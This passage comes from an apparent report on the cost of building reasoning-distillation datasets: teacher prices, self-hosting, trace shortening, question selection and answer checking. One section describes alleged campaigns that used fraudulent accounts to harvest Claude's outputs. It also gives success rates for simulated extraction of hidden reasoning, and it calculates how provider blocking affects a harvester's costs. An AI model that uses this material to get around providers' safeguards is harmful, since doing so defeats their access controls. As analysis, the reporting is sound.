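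If step j costs cⱼ and a fraction sⱼ of examples survive it, the formula for m steps becomes

**cost = N × [c₁ / (s₁s₂…sₘ) + c₂ / (s₂…sₘ) + … + cₘ / sₘ]**

Each step has to process enough examples to allow for failures at that step and every later one, so the first step processes the most. If each of three steps costs one cent per example and 80% of examples survive each step, a finished example costs 4.8 cents instead of three. Moving a strict check earlier saves the cost of running later steps on examples it would reject, and filtering questions before asking the teacher saves money for the same reason.

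The extra steps seem to help. In a comparison using 2,000 examples, Crouse and colleagues got 28.5% on a test of multi-turn tool use with the full process and 25.4% without the step that works out the calls again. Replacing the teacher with the much smaller gpt-oss-20B gave 26.4%. They note that the smaller model can run on a consumer laptop, in which case a small project would mainly need time and electricity. They also warn that a process with so many stages would become far more expensive with a frontier model as the teacher.

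### Running the teacher on rented GPUs

Instead of paying for each token, a buyer can rent GPUs and run an open-weight teacher. The cost per trace then depends on how many tokens the machine can produce in an hour. *Compress-Distill* ran Qwen3.5-397B on one machine with eight H100s and produced 283,335 traces with correct answers in about 43.5 hours, or 348 GPU-hours.

At the $2.96 per GPU-hour used for s1, the work cost about $1,030, or 0.36 cents per kept trace. At the $20 per hour that *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* assumes for a machine with eight H100s, it cost $870, or 0.31 cents per kept trace. Both figures include the cost of generating the rejected answers.

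The yield is less certain because the paper's question counts differ. It gives a total of 345,383 questions, which would mean that 82% of them produced a correct trace. The yield per request would then be lower, since the researchers repeated the questions that the teacher got wrong. However, the training questions in the paper's list of datasets add up to only 310,932, which would make the yield per question 91%. The larger total may include about 34,000 second attempts, in which case 82% is the yield per request. The cost per kept trace is the same either way.

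The cost was low largely because of the questions used. Multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams supplied 59% of the kept traces, and algebra word problems with multiple-choice answers supplied another 31%. The kept traces averaged about 2,500 tokens, while traces for the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond averaged 6,923. A trace of that length would cost about one cent at the same speed, and more after allowing for the teacher's lower success rate on such questions.

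Self-hosting was much cheaper than a closed teacher would have been, but it had no clear advantage over buying from an open one. If the rejected answers were as long as the kept ones, and there were about 62,000 of them, the teacher wrote about 860 million tokens. Buying that many output tokens would cost:

- about $12,000 from GPT-5.2
- about $1,560 from Qwen3-235B
- about $350 from DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale

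These models differ in quality and would write traces of different lengths, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that some API providers run open models more efficiently, or sell them more cheaply, than one research team could on a rented machine.

Whether self-hosting makes sense also depends on the number of traces. At the speed reported in *Compress-Distill*, 10,000 traces would take about an hour and a half and cost $36. An engineer could easily spend longer than that getting a model of this size to run on eight GPUs, and the team would be paying rent on them during that time too. Self-hosting makes more sense for hundreds of thousands of traces, or for a team that already has the machines.

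### Longer traces, higher bills

Once a buyer has chosen a teacher, the length of the traces usually has the largest effect on the cost. In *Compress-Distill*, the teacher used an average of 604 tokens on MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic problems, and more than 11 times as many on GPQA Diamond. At GPT-5.2's price, the output costs 0.8 cents per trace for MultiArith and 9.7 cents for GPQA Diamond. The teacher also fails more often on hard questions. *Compress-Distill* obtained correct traces for 99% of the MultiArith questions and 68% of those in GPQA Diamond. Even if the teacher tried each question only once and its rejected answers were no longer than the kept ones, a kept GPQA trace would cost about 17 times as much as a kept MultiArith trace.

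Much of a long trace consists of checking, backtracking and repetition. *Compress-Distill* mainly examines whether the student needs all of it. The study collected about 283,000 correct traces from Qwen3.5-397B and 282,000 from gpt-oss-120B, then had two other models rewrite each trace in a shorter form that kept the essential steps. Llama-3.3-70B reduced the Qwen traces to 14% of their original length in characters, and Ministral-3-14B reduced them to 9%. They reduced the gpt-oss traces, which were shorter to begin with, to 21% and 15% respectively.

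The researchers trained four student models of 0.8 to 20 billion parameters, each for one epoch. They used full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters. For the three smaller students they also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. Some students learned from the raw traces, some from one of the shortened sets, and some from the answers alone. The tests covered mathematics, science, medicine and general knowledge.

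Shortening cut the number of training tokens to between 12% and 30% of the original and made training 2.0 to 7.6 times faster. However, the raw traces produced the most accurate student in every combination of teacher, student and training method. Two of the results with full fine-tuning show the size of the loss:

| Teacher | Student | Raw traces | Shortened by Llama | Shortened by Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
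| Qwen3.5-397B | Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6% | 83.4% | 81.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 84.4% | 77.6% | 76.7% |

With the Qwen teacher and full fine-tuning, the three larger students lost the most in medicine, by 4.7 to 8.5 points, and the least in science, by 1.4 to 4.0 points. The researchers suggest that medical traces are dense with facts such as drug names and doses, so less can be safely removed. Removing the reasoning altogether was much worse. Under full fine-tuning, the Qwen3.5-9B student trained on answers alone scored 55.0% and almost always wrote until it reached the token limit.

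The results might reflect how much text each student saw, so the researchers also trained students on raw Qwen traces cut to the length of Ministral's versions, with the final answers kept. With LoRA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.7% after training on the cut traces and 62.1% after training on Ministral's rewrites. With full fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B did slightly better with the cut traces, scoring 83.0% against 81.7%. Rewriting traces is therefore safer than cutting them, especially for weaker students, but not always better.

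Shortening traces adds to the cost of generating them, because the teacher still has to write each trace in full before it can be rewritten. Rewriting the Qwen traces took 9.2 GPU-hours with Ministral and 66.5 with Llama, or about $27 and $197 at $2.96 per GPU-hour. One full fine-tuning run of Qwen3.5-9B then took 3.0 GPU-hours on Ministral's versions and 4.1 on Llama's, compared with 26.7 on the raw traces. These savings covered the cost of Ministral's rewriting in the first run and Llama's after three. The students trained on shortened traces also produced outputs 3 to 19 times shorter, which makes them less expensive to test and use.

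A teacher that generates shorter traces reduces the cost of generating them. The gpt-oss traces averaged about 1,100 tokens and would cost about 44% as much as the Qwen traces at the same price per token. Yet students trained on the raw gpt-oss traces matched or outscored those trained on the raw Qwen traces in all seven combinations of student and training method. Llama-3.1-8B with full fine-tuning scored 75.4% with gpt-oss traces and 71.5% with Qwen traces, while Qwen3.5-9B scored 86.6% with either.

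Part of the gap comes from the tests' limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, which students trained on the longer traces hit more often. Llama-3.1-8B trained with LoRA hit the limit on 15.4% of questions after learning from Qwen's traces and on 4.4% after learning from gpt-oss's. The two teachers also differ in ways other than trace length. Still, a buyer shouldn't assume that a teacher with longer traces is worth the extra money, and a trial with a few thousand traces from each would cost little.

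For agents, the teacher may not need to complete the task. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* limited the teacher to a few turns after it took over from the student. On a set of command-line tasks, a student trained with three turns of help scored 5.4 points higher than the best one trained only on complete demonstrations, and spending on the teacher fell by 83%. The confidence interval for the gain is wide, from 0.4 to 10.4 points. On HotpotQA, two turns raised the score by 0.5 points and saved 20%.

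Training on some of the teacher's later steps may even lower accuracy. With the method in which the teacher helped only after a failure, dropping everything beyond the teacher's third turn removed just 1.6% of the HotpotQA training tokens and raised accuracy by 0.34 points. The researchers suspect that the longest continuations come from cases where the teacher itself was struggling. If so, paying to generate every step sometimes means paying for the worst examples in the dataset.

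## What access limits and hidden reasoning add to the price

The prices above assume that the buyer receives every token the teacher writes. Developers of closed reasoning models often return only a summary of the reasoning, or only the answer, but charge for all of the reasoning. Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models. A buyer may therefore get less for the money, or have no permitted way to buy the traces.

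### Paying for hidden reasoning

Anthropic gives customers of its Claude 4 models a summary of the reasoning but charges them for the full text, according to its documentation page *Extended thinking*. Elsewhere in its documentation, Anthropic applies the same rule to requests that return no reasoning at all. The rule also covers Claude on Amazon's Bedrock service, and AWS's own *Extended thinking* page warns that the output tokens on the bill will not match those in the response. Google has also charged for reasoning as output. In *Do thinkingBudget tokens count toward billed output in Gemini 2.5 Flash?*, a post on Google's developer forum, Allan quotes a price of $2.50 per million output tokens for that older model, "including thinking tokens".

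The price per request stays the same when a provider hides the reasoning, but the buyer gets fewer tokens to train on. If the teacher writes r tokens of reasoning and a tokens of answer, and the buyer sees only v tokens of reasoning or summary, then

**price per usable token = output price × (r + a) / (v + a)**

Take the 4,000-token output from the earlier examples, and suppose that 3,500 tokens are reasoning and 500 are the answer. At GPT-5.2's price of $14 per million, the output costs 5.6 cents. If a summary is a tenth as long as the reasoning, the buyer pays the following:

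| What the provider returns | Usable tokens | Price per million usable tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning and answer | 4,000 | $14 |
| Summary and answer | 850 | $66 |
| Answer alone | 500 | $112 |

A dataset of 10,000 kept traces would still cost $713 but would contain 8.5 million tokens of the teacher's output instead of 40 million.

These ratios may overstate the loss, because a good summary carries more information per token than a rambling trace. In *Compress-Distill*, student models lost far less accuracy when trained on shortened traces than when trained without any reasoning. But the models that shortened those traces were prompted to keep the essential steps, and a provider's summary may omit some of them. AWS also notes that the summarising model's instructions can change, so a large dataset could contain summaries of several kinds.

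### What the hidden part is worth to a student

OpenAI has directly tested how much a student loses when it cannot learn from the teacher's full reasoning. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes how researchers trained students from the same pretrained model, some on the teacher's exact reasoning traces and others on what a user would normally see. The visible material consisted of final answers, reasoning summaries and records of tool use, according to *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The researchers then compared the students on cybersecurity benchmarks.

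After SFT, the students trained on exact traces generally did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that, after further reinforcement learning, this advantage persisted when the students could use more computing on each problem, which suggests that it shrank or disappeared when they could use less. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning lets a student work out its own way of reasoning, which would make the teacher's exact wording less important.

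If that is right, a buyer who can afford reinforcement learning loses less from hidden reasoning than one who relies on SFT. But neither news report gives the size of the gap, so the extra value of an exact trace is hard to estimate.

OpenAI ran this study on its own teacher model, chose the tests, and published the result as part of an argument for protecting its models' reasoning. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the experiment because they don't have the exact traces. The direction of the SFT result is plausible, since *Compress-Distill* also found that students learned most from full traces, but the study is weak evidence for a large effect.

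### The harvesting campaigns

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's output. The accounts allegedly generated over 16 million exchanges, an average of nearly 700 each. Anthropic attributed roughly four fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax and less than 1% to DeepSeek.

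Anthropic attributes each campaign to a company "with high confidence", but its evidence comes from its own records and it competes with the companies it accuses. In written testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) also finds strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but cautions that distillation is far from the only factor.

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, reports that US officials raised the distillation of US models with Chinese regulators at a meeting in July. According to a US official, the regulators called distillation a standard development technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

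Anthropic's account gives the number of exchanges but not their length, so any estimate of the bill depends on assumptions about tokens. The table uses GPT-5.2's output price and a quarter of that for input, as before, and compares three cases:

- a short reply, with 300 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens (1.5 cents)
- a reasoning question, with 300 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens (5.7 cents)
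- one turn of an agent's work, with 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens (9.8 cents)

| Company | Exchanges | If all short replies | If all reasoning questions | If all agent turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | $2,300 | $8,600 | $14,700 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | $51,000 | $194,000 | $333,000 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | $196,000 | $742,000 | $1.27 million |
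| **Total** | **about 16.6 million** | **$249,000** | **$944,000** | **$1.62 million** |

The last column probably fits Moonshot and MiniMax best, because Anthropic says they mainly sought coding, tool use and other agent skills. Caching could cut the cost of an agent turn to 4.1 cents and the total to about $680,000, if 90% of the input came from the cache at a tenth of the usual price. The teacher's price matters just as much. Across the three cases, the total would run from about $53,000 to $350,000 if output cost $3 per million tokens, and from $530,000 to $3.5 million if it cost $30.

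These are list-price equivalents, and the companies may have paid very different amounts. Not every exchange produced a training example, since DeepSeek used some of its requests to have Claude grade answers. Even $1.62 million is less than a third of the published training cost of DeepSeek-V3. At list prices, any of the three companies could have afforded the teacher's output, and a small research group could have afforded DeepSeek's alleged share.

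A buyer can also spread the cost over several students. According to Clubic, a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team can pay for a difficult answer once and reuse it in several rounds of training. In a 2024 Chinese study, researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper model, which gave them 10,750 bilingual examples. This halved the number of o1 answers needed per example, though a translation adds less than a new problem would.

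### Enforcement as a cost factor

In October, Anthropic cited "early evidence" that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers obtain by around 90 to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

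It is tempting to conclude that each trace now costs 10 to 100 times as much, but that is only true if distillers pay the full price for requests that fail. Let c be the cost of a successful request, f the share of requests that succeed, and b the charge for a blocked request as a fraction of c. Then

**cost per trace obtained = c × [1 + b × (1/f − 1)]**

When b is 1, the cost is c/f, which gives the factors of 10 and 100. When b is 0, the price per trace doesn't change at all. Anthropic's policy lies somewhere above zero. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that since 24 September the company has charged for some requests that its filters block before the model answers. If the charge covers only the input, the increase depends on how much text the request contains:

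| Charge for a blocked request | Reasoning question, 90% blocked | Reasoning question, 99% blocked | Agent turn, 90% blocked | Agent turn, 99% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 cents | 5.7 cents | 9.8 cents | 9.8 cents |
| Input only | 6.7 cents | 16 cents | 73 cents | $7.03 |
| Full price | 57 cents | $5.71 | 98 cents | $9.80 |

An input charge would at most about triple the cost for someone asking short questions. It would raise the cost of agent traces far more, because most of their cost is input. At the full price, a harvest as large as the February campaigns, made up entirely of reasoning questions, would cost between $9.4 million and $94 million instead of $944,000.

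If blocked requests are free, enforcement slows the distiller down and uses up accounts rather than adding to the bill. With the same accounts sending requests at the same rate, collecting traces that used to take a month would take ten months if 90% of requests failed, and more than eight years if 99% did. Providers also close accounts. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands, sometimes within two hours of a campaign's start. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week, and the pace increased over the summer.

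OpenAI's tests suggest a similar reduction. Asianet Newsable reports that simulated attempts to extract hidden reasoning from an earlier request had an average success rate of 54% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, one success would take about 500 attempts instead of two for an earlier request, and about 111 instead of four for the current one. Real distillers may do better or worse than OpenAI's automated ones.

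The evidence does not justify putting the full factor of 10 to 100 into a budget. As KultureGeek points out, Anthropic measured the fall on its own platform, without an independent audit, and distillers may have gone to other providers. If they sent fewer requests, the amount of data would fall without any change in the cost of each trace. The figures also concern hidden reasoning, so they are of little use for estimating the price of collecting ordinary visible answers.

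Enforcement costs the provider money too. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens. At GPT-5.2's output price, each trillion would be worth $14 million if it were all output, and considerably less if it were mostly input. This traffic was larger than the February campaigns, which totalled about 360 billion tokens even if every exchange was an agent turn. Legitimate customers lose little by comparison. The Straits Times gives Anthropic's false-positive rate as less than 0.1%, so even if customers paid full price for wrongly blocked requests, those requests would add about 0.1% to an ordinary bill.

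### Switching to an open-weight teacher

An open-weight teacher avoids all these costs because its reasoning is fully visible and anyone with enough GPUs can run it without an account. It is also cheaper. GPT-5.2's list price per output token is 34 times that of DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, and its cost per usable token is about 160 times as high if the buyer gets only a summary of the reasoning.

Since the closed teacher was already more expensive, the main reason to choose it is that it may be more capable. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A distiller who switches to an open teacher therefore gives up about four months of progress, or can wait that long for an open model to catch up. This limits how much enforcement can add to the price of a capability. If a distiller starts collecting traces from a new closed model and blocked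 requests stretch a one-month job to ten months, an open model would match the teacher about six months before the job was finished.

Four months is an average, so the lag could be longer in a particular domain. It could also grow if enforcement works, because some open models may owe part of their ability to closed ones. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models while developing GLM-5.3. The Tribune reports that a US government-linked assessment centre judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. If the allegation is true, people who now use GLM-5.3 as a teacher benefit from harvesting that someone else paid for. Stricter enforcement could then leave them with weaker open teachers in future, though models already released would remain available.

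A better teacher may not improve the student anyway. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) reports a meaningful improvement in a model trained for financial reasoning on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model. A second model, trained on its own output, reached the same score. The stronger teacher therefore added no measurable benefit on that test, and access to a closed model might not have helped either. The researchers work for CTGT, which sells AI to financial firms. The student's pretraining may have already covered finance well, and a student with little knowledge of a field has less to gain from training on its own answers.

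OpenAI's comparison doesn't show whether a closed model is worth using as a teacher, because both of its training sets came from the same kind of teacher. A buyer would need to compare the closed model's visible output with the full traces of the best open model. A pilot with a few thousand traces from an open teacher would cost about $5 to $50 at the prices above, and would show whether the student improves enough without a closed one.

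Open teachers may lose this advantage. Zhu Wenjia, who leads work on later-stage training at ByteDance, expects models to do more of their thinking in internal states instead of readable text. In IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”*, he argues that this will make the reasoning data people can collect stranger and less valuable. He also warns that adding a lot of distilled data makes it hard for a developer to tell whether its own pretraining has improved. That problem matters much less to someone who wants one capability in an existing student than to a company trying to reach the frontier.

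## Choosing questions and checking answers

When the teacher model is cheap, the cost of a dataset depends mostly on which questions the buyer chooses and how closely anyone checks the answers. Some of this curation takes a few minutes on an ordinary computer, but some needs another model, billed by the token, and checking answers in a field without answer keys may take a specialist's time.

The best-documented recipe is the one for OpenThoughts3, a dataset Guha and colleagues released in June 2025. They divided the work into six stages. At each stage they built competing datasets of 31,600 examples, trained the same 7-billion-parameter student on each, and generally used the best option in the next stage. The teacher's answers for one of these datasets cost about $300 through DeepSeek's API, or just under a cent per trace.

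| Stage | Options compared | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Question sources | 62 sources, one at a time | A ranking for each field |
| Mixing | The top 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 sources | One source for mathematics, two each for code and science |
| Question filtering | Difficulty ratings, answer length, text classifiers, similarity measures | The hardest questions for code, those with the longest answers for mathematics and science |
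| Duplicates and repeated answers | Three levels of duplicate removal, with 1, 4 or 16 answers per question | 16 answers per question, with exact duplicates removed except in code |
| Answer filtering | Model graders, majority votes, answer length and others | None |
| Teacher | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | QwQ-32B |

### Finding questions

People write questions for exams or online forums, and models can write them from scratch or create them from existing text. Guha and colleagues tried all three kinds and found that none was clearly best. In mathematics, training on a set of model-written questions gave an average score of 58.8% on the mathematics tests, and training on a set of competition problems written by people gave 58.5%.

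Individual sources differed much more. Students trained on the best code source averaged 17 points more across all the tests than students trained on the worst. That gap is a reason to compare sources before generating a large dataset, but the comparison is expensive. At $300 each, the answers for all 62 sources would cost about $18,600, before any training. A buyer interested only in science could generate answers for just the 14 science sources for about $4,200.

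When a field has no ready-made question sets, questions can be taken from its textbooks. One of the two science sources was built this way, in five passes with a model. The first pass extracted the text from the PDFs, and the second picked out questions and answers. The third rewrote each question so that it could be answered without the book, and the last two removed unsuitable questions. This produced about 46,000 questions.

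Combining many sources made the students worse. Students trained on the two best code sources averaged 41.3%, while those trained on the top 16 averaged 36.4%. The extra variety did not make up for the weaker questions. However, the ranking of sources depends on the tests the team used to choose them. The top mathematics source consists of model-written variations on the training half of a benchmark, and the other half of that benchmark supplies one of the three mathematics tests. The final student also did well on four tests the team had held back, so the choice was probably sound, but a buyer with different goals might rank the sources differently.

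### Removing duplicates and test questions

Finding duplicates means comparing strings of text, which uses no tokens and very little computing time. Guha and colleagues found no clear trend in whether deduplication helped.

Removing test questions from the training data matters more, because a student that has already seen them can score well without being any more capable. The team discarded a training question if it shared a run of 13 tokens with any test question, or if the two texts were at least 75% similar according to this formula:

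**similarity = 100 × length of longest common subsequence / length of the longer text**

A common subsequence is a series of characters that appear in the same order in both texts, possibly with other characters in between. To set the thresholds, the team built a trial set of 3,092 test questions and 3,000 unrelated ones. Some of the test questions were copied exactly, and others were disguised with synonyms or new formatting. The method missed 12 of the copies and wrongly discarded 1.4% of the unrelated questions. Building the trial set took labour, but others can reuse the thresholds for free.

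### Filtering by difficulty

The two filters that worked best both use a small model. One keeps the questions the model rates as most difficult, and the other keeps those to which it gives the longest answers. According to Guha and colleagues, the best filter improved average scores over random selection by 4% in mathematics and 6% in code.

This kind of processing can cost very little. In *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, to rewrite 59,000 reasoning traces in three forms. They wanted traces that another model could look up while solving a problem, and did no fine-tuning, but the small model still had to read every trace and write something about it, as in curation. The three passes used 489 million input tokens at $0.075 per million and 94 million output tokens at $0.30 per million, and cost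 $64.74 in total. Each pass cost between $19 and $27, or less than a twentieth of a cent per trace.

At those prices, filtering is cheap even at large scale. Guha and colleagues had to start filtering with three million questions to get enough mathematics examples for the final dataset. If each question has 300 tokens and the model's answer has 500, one pass over all of them costs about $520. They used a different model, GPT-4.1-mini, so their bill may have been several times higher.

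In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, a survey of more than 150 studies and reports, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that a question's difficulty depends on the student model. One model may be unable to solve a question that another already answers correctly every time. Filtering precisely by difficulty therefore requires the actual student to attempt each question several times, and a buyer who changes students has to repeat those attempts with the new one.

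Easy questions can still help. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), student models improved on other tests after training only on problems they could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. A buyer with few questions could keep the easy ones and expect some benefit.

### Asking for several answers

Taking several answers to each question instead of finding more questions seems to lower quality little, if at all. For science questions, Guha and colleagues tried nine combinations of duplicate removal and repeated answers, and the average scores all fell between 34.2% and 36.2%. They chose sixteen answers per question mainly because it made the dataset easier to expand, so the final 1.2 million examples use only about 75,000 questions.

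Yu and colleagues generated 64,000 mathematics traces from 500 questions with 128 answers each, and another 64,000 from 16,000 questions with four answers each. They kept only the correct traces from each set. The student models trained on the two sets had almost identical average scores.

This makes little difference to the budget if the questions are free, but it can decide whether a project is affordable if specialists have to write them. Suppose each question takes a specialist one hour at $100. Writing 16,000 questions would cost $1.6 million, while writing 500 would cost $50,000. The 64,000 answers would cost about $3,650 either way, using GPT-5.2 at the length assumed earlier. The saving is less certain outside mathematics. Five hundred questions may be enough to teach a way of reasoning, but they could miss whole topics in a field with many separate facts.

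### Whether to check the answers

Li and colleagues divide training data by how it can be verified. A program can compare a mathematical answer with a key, run code against tests, or check whether a task in a simulated environment ended in the right state. Medical and safety questions often have no such check, so a person or a model has to judge the answers.

Automatic checks make mistakes too. Guha and colleagues ran a rule-based checker on an earlier dataset of 114,000 examples that a model grader had already screened, and the checker kept only 83,000. A student trained on those 83,000 scored 22.7% on the 2025 AIME, while one trained on all 114,000 scored 44.0%. Li and colleagues note that such rules can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. Superficial features of an answer can sway model graders.

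More surprisingly, checking answers may not help. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 mathematics answers, applied each filter, and trained on 31,600 of the answers that passed. Training on a random selection gave an average of 64.8% on the mathematics tests, compared with 61.4% for answers approved by a GPT grader and 65.6% for all 63,200 answers. For code, they had a model write unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a piece of code works. Training on examples that passed gave 36.0% on one coding benchmark, compared with 38.5% for a random sample.

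More recent work supports this finding. Yu and colleagues had a small teacher answer 3,000 mathematics questions 16 times each, which gave 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 incorrect ones. Students trained only on the incorrect traces improved 94.7% as much as those trained on the correct ones. They also improved on the training questions, where one 4-billion-parameter student gained 21.5 points from incorrect traces and 23.3 from correct ones. If it had mainly memorised the wrong answers, its score should have fallen. Yu and colleagues conclude that students mostly learn how to organise their reasoning, and that a trace with one wrong step still demonstrates this.

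*Hint Tuning* (2026) is weaker support. A student trained on 1,000 unfiltered traces scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, and one trained on only the 421 correct ones scored 43.3%. The second student had less than half as much data, and the gap amounts to two problems out of 30.

However, when Guha and colleagues compared verified and unverified versions of their 114,000-example dataset, verification lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's average from 45.0% to 41.9% but raised a 32-billion-parameter student's from 62.1% to 64.5%. Larger students may benefit more from verified data, but one comparison isn't enough to be sure.

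I would skip answer checking for a small student in mathematics or code and spend the money on more traces. The students in these experiments probably knew most of the mathematics already, so they had little to learn from a wrong trace except its structure. I would be more careful in other fields, because a student could learn a false fact from, for example, a wrong trace about a drug.

A correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined medical reasoning step by step in a base model and a distilled version of it. On the 784 questions that both answered correctly, 22.1% of the base model's steps contained errors, compared with 37.5% of the distilled model's. All of these traces would pass a check of the final answer alone, so a buyer who needs reliable reasoning also has to pay for a person or a model to check the steps.

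### Choosing the teacher

The last stage of the OpenThoughts3 recipe compared teachers. In mathematics, students of QwQ-32B averaged 71.6% and students of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 64.8%. The teachers themselves were nearly equal. R1 averaged 65.3% over twelve tests and QwQ-32B averaged 64.2%, with QwQ-32B ahead on six of them. Although people often cite this result as a weaker model teaching better than a stronger one, it is safer to conclude that small differences in teachers' test scores do not predict how well their students will do. *Compress-Distill*, discussed above, supports this conclusion, since the teacher with shorter and cheaper traces taught at least as well.

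A formatting fault can waste a whole dataset. The third teacher, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, often leaves out the tags that mark where its code begins, and the testing software counts such answers as wrong. Its students scored 0.5% on the code tests. Anyone who reads a few dozen answers before generating all 31,600 could notice the missing tags.

### Small selected sets and large ones

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach to OpenThoughts3, starting with tens of millions of mathematics problems and keeping 817. They first removed every problem that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve in a few attempts. Stronger models, including R1, then attempted the rest repeatedly, and the team kept only problems with low success rates. They collected solutions from human experts and several models, discarded the incorrect ones, and studied the rest together to decide what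 a good solution looks like. They then used rules and a model to pick the best solution for each problem.

Their experiments suggest that the choice of problems and the choice of solutions both matter. The team sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five levels according to how well they were organised, explained and checked. Students trained on the top level scored about 15 points higher on AIME24 than those trained on the bottom level. The team also trained three students on sets of 500 problems that differed in difficulty, using the same teacher for all three. Replacing easy problems with past AIME problems raised the AIME24 score by 16%, to 51.5%. Training on past AIME problems gave that student an advantage on AIME24, but it also scored highest on MATH500, which was more similar to the other two students' training problems.

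With a small training set, less of the money goes to the teacher's tokens and more to selection. LIMO's 817 traces would cost between $1 and $46 at the two prices used for s1, if they were 4,000 tokens long. The first screening alone would cost about $5,200 if it covered 10 million problems, with three attempts of 500 tokens each, at the prices Arabzadeh and colleagues paid. That is more than $6 for every trace kept, not counting the stronger models' attempts or the authors' time.

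Most of the money for OpenThoughts3 went on traces. Generating 1.2 million of them with QwQ-32B took 22,000 H100-hours, which would cost about $65,000 at $2.96 per GPU-hour, or 5.4 cents per trace. By the estimate above, filtering the mathematics questions costs less than a tenth of a cent per mathematics example. These figures exclude the experiments that compared options for the recipe, which a newcomer can skip only in the fields those experiments covered. At the rate Guha and colleagues paid DeepSeek for their smaller datasets, the same number of traces would have cost about $11,400, so self-hosting again looks more expensive, although QwQ-32B may have written longer traces.

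It is hard to say which approach gives the better student. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on their 817 examples and on the older 114,000-example OpenThoughts dataset. Averaged over AIME24, MATH500 and a third test, AMC23, the student trained on the small set scored 81.3% and the other scored 70.4%. But Guha and colleagues report 83.7% on the same three tests for their own 32-billion-parameter student trained on the larger dataset. The two teams may have used different training and testing settings, and the 13-point gap between their results for the larger dataset is bigger than the 11-point advantage Ye and colleagues found for the small one. With a 7-billion-parameter student, Guha and colleagues also got better results from OpenThoughts3 than from LIMO or s1.1.

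The small-set approach depends heavily on what the student already knows. Ye and colleagues trained an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples, and it scored 10.0% on AIME24, compared with 57.1% for the newer model. Li and colleagues also conclude that a few demonstrations work only when the skill is already within the base model's reach. Anyone working in a field the student knows poorly should therefore expect to need a larger set.

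### Paying for checks without an answer key

An answer key costs almost nothing to use, because a program can compare thousands of answers with it in seconds. Without one, a model or a specialist has to read each trace. The table shows the cost of 1,000 checks, assuming that a model grader reads 3,000 tokens and writes a 100-token verdict per trace, and that a specialist takes ten minutes per trace. Input makes up most of a grader's bill, so for GPT-5.2 the table uses the actual input price of $1.75 per million tokens instead of assuming, as earlier, a quarter of the output price. The specialists' hourly rates are assumptions, because pay varies widely between fields and countries.

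| Who checks | What 1,000 checks consume | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A program with an answer key | Seconds of computer time | Close to zero |
| A small model at Flash-Lite prices | 3.1 million tokens | $0.26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 million tokens | $7 |
| A specialist at $50 an hour | 167 hours | $8,300 |
| A specialist at $100 an hour | 167 hours | $16,700 |
| A specialist at $200 an hour | 167 hours | $33,300 |

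The same 1,000 traces cost about $57 from GPT-5.2 and $2 from DeepSeek, so a specialist's check costs over a hundred times as much as the trace. Rejections add to the cost. If the specialist accepts 70% of the traces, getting 1,000 good ones takes 1,429 checks and 238 hours. Checking 10,000 traces takes one person about 1,670 hours, nearly a full working year, and checking a million would take roughly a hundred people the same time.

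A model grader is the cheap alternative, but someone has to make sure it grades well. Li and colleagues describe the extra material that such datasets need, including written criteria, supporting evidence and records of disagreement. They also warn that a student may learn a particular grader's preferences. A buyer in a new field would probably still need specialists to write the criteria and test the grader on some examples.

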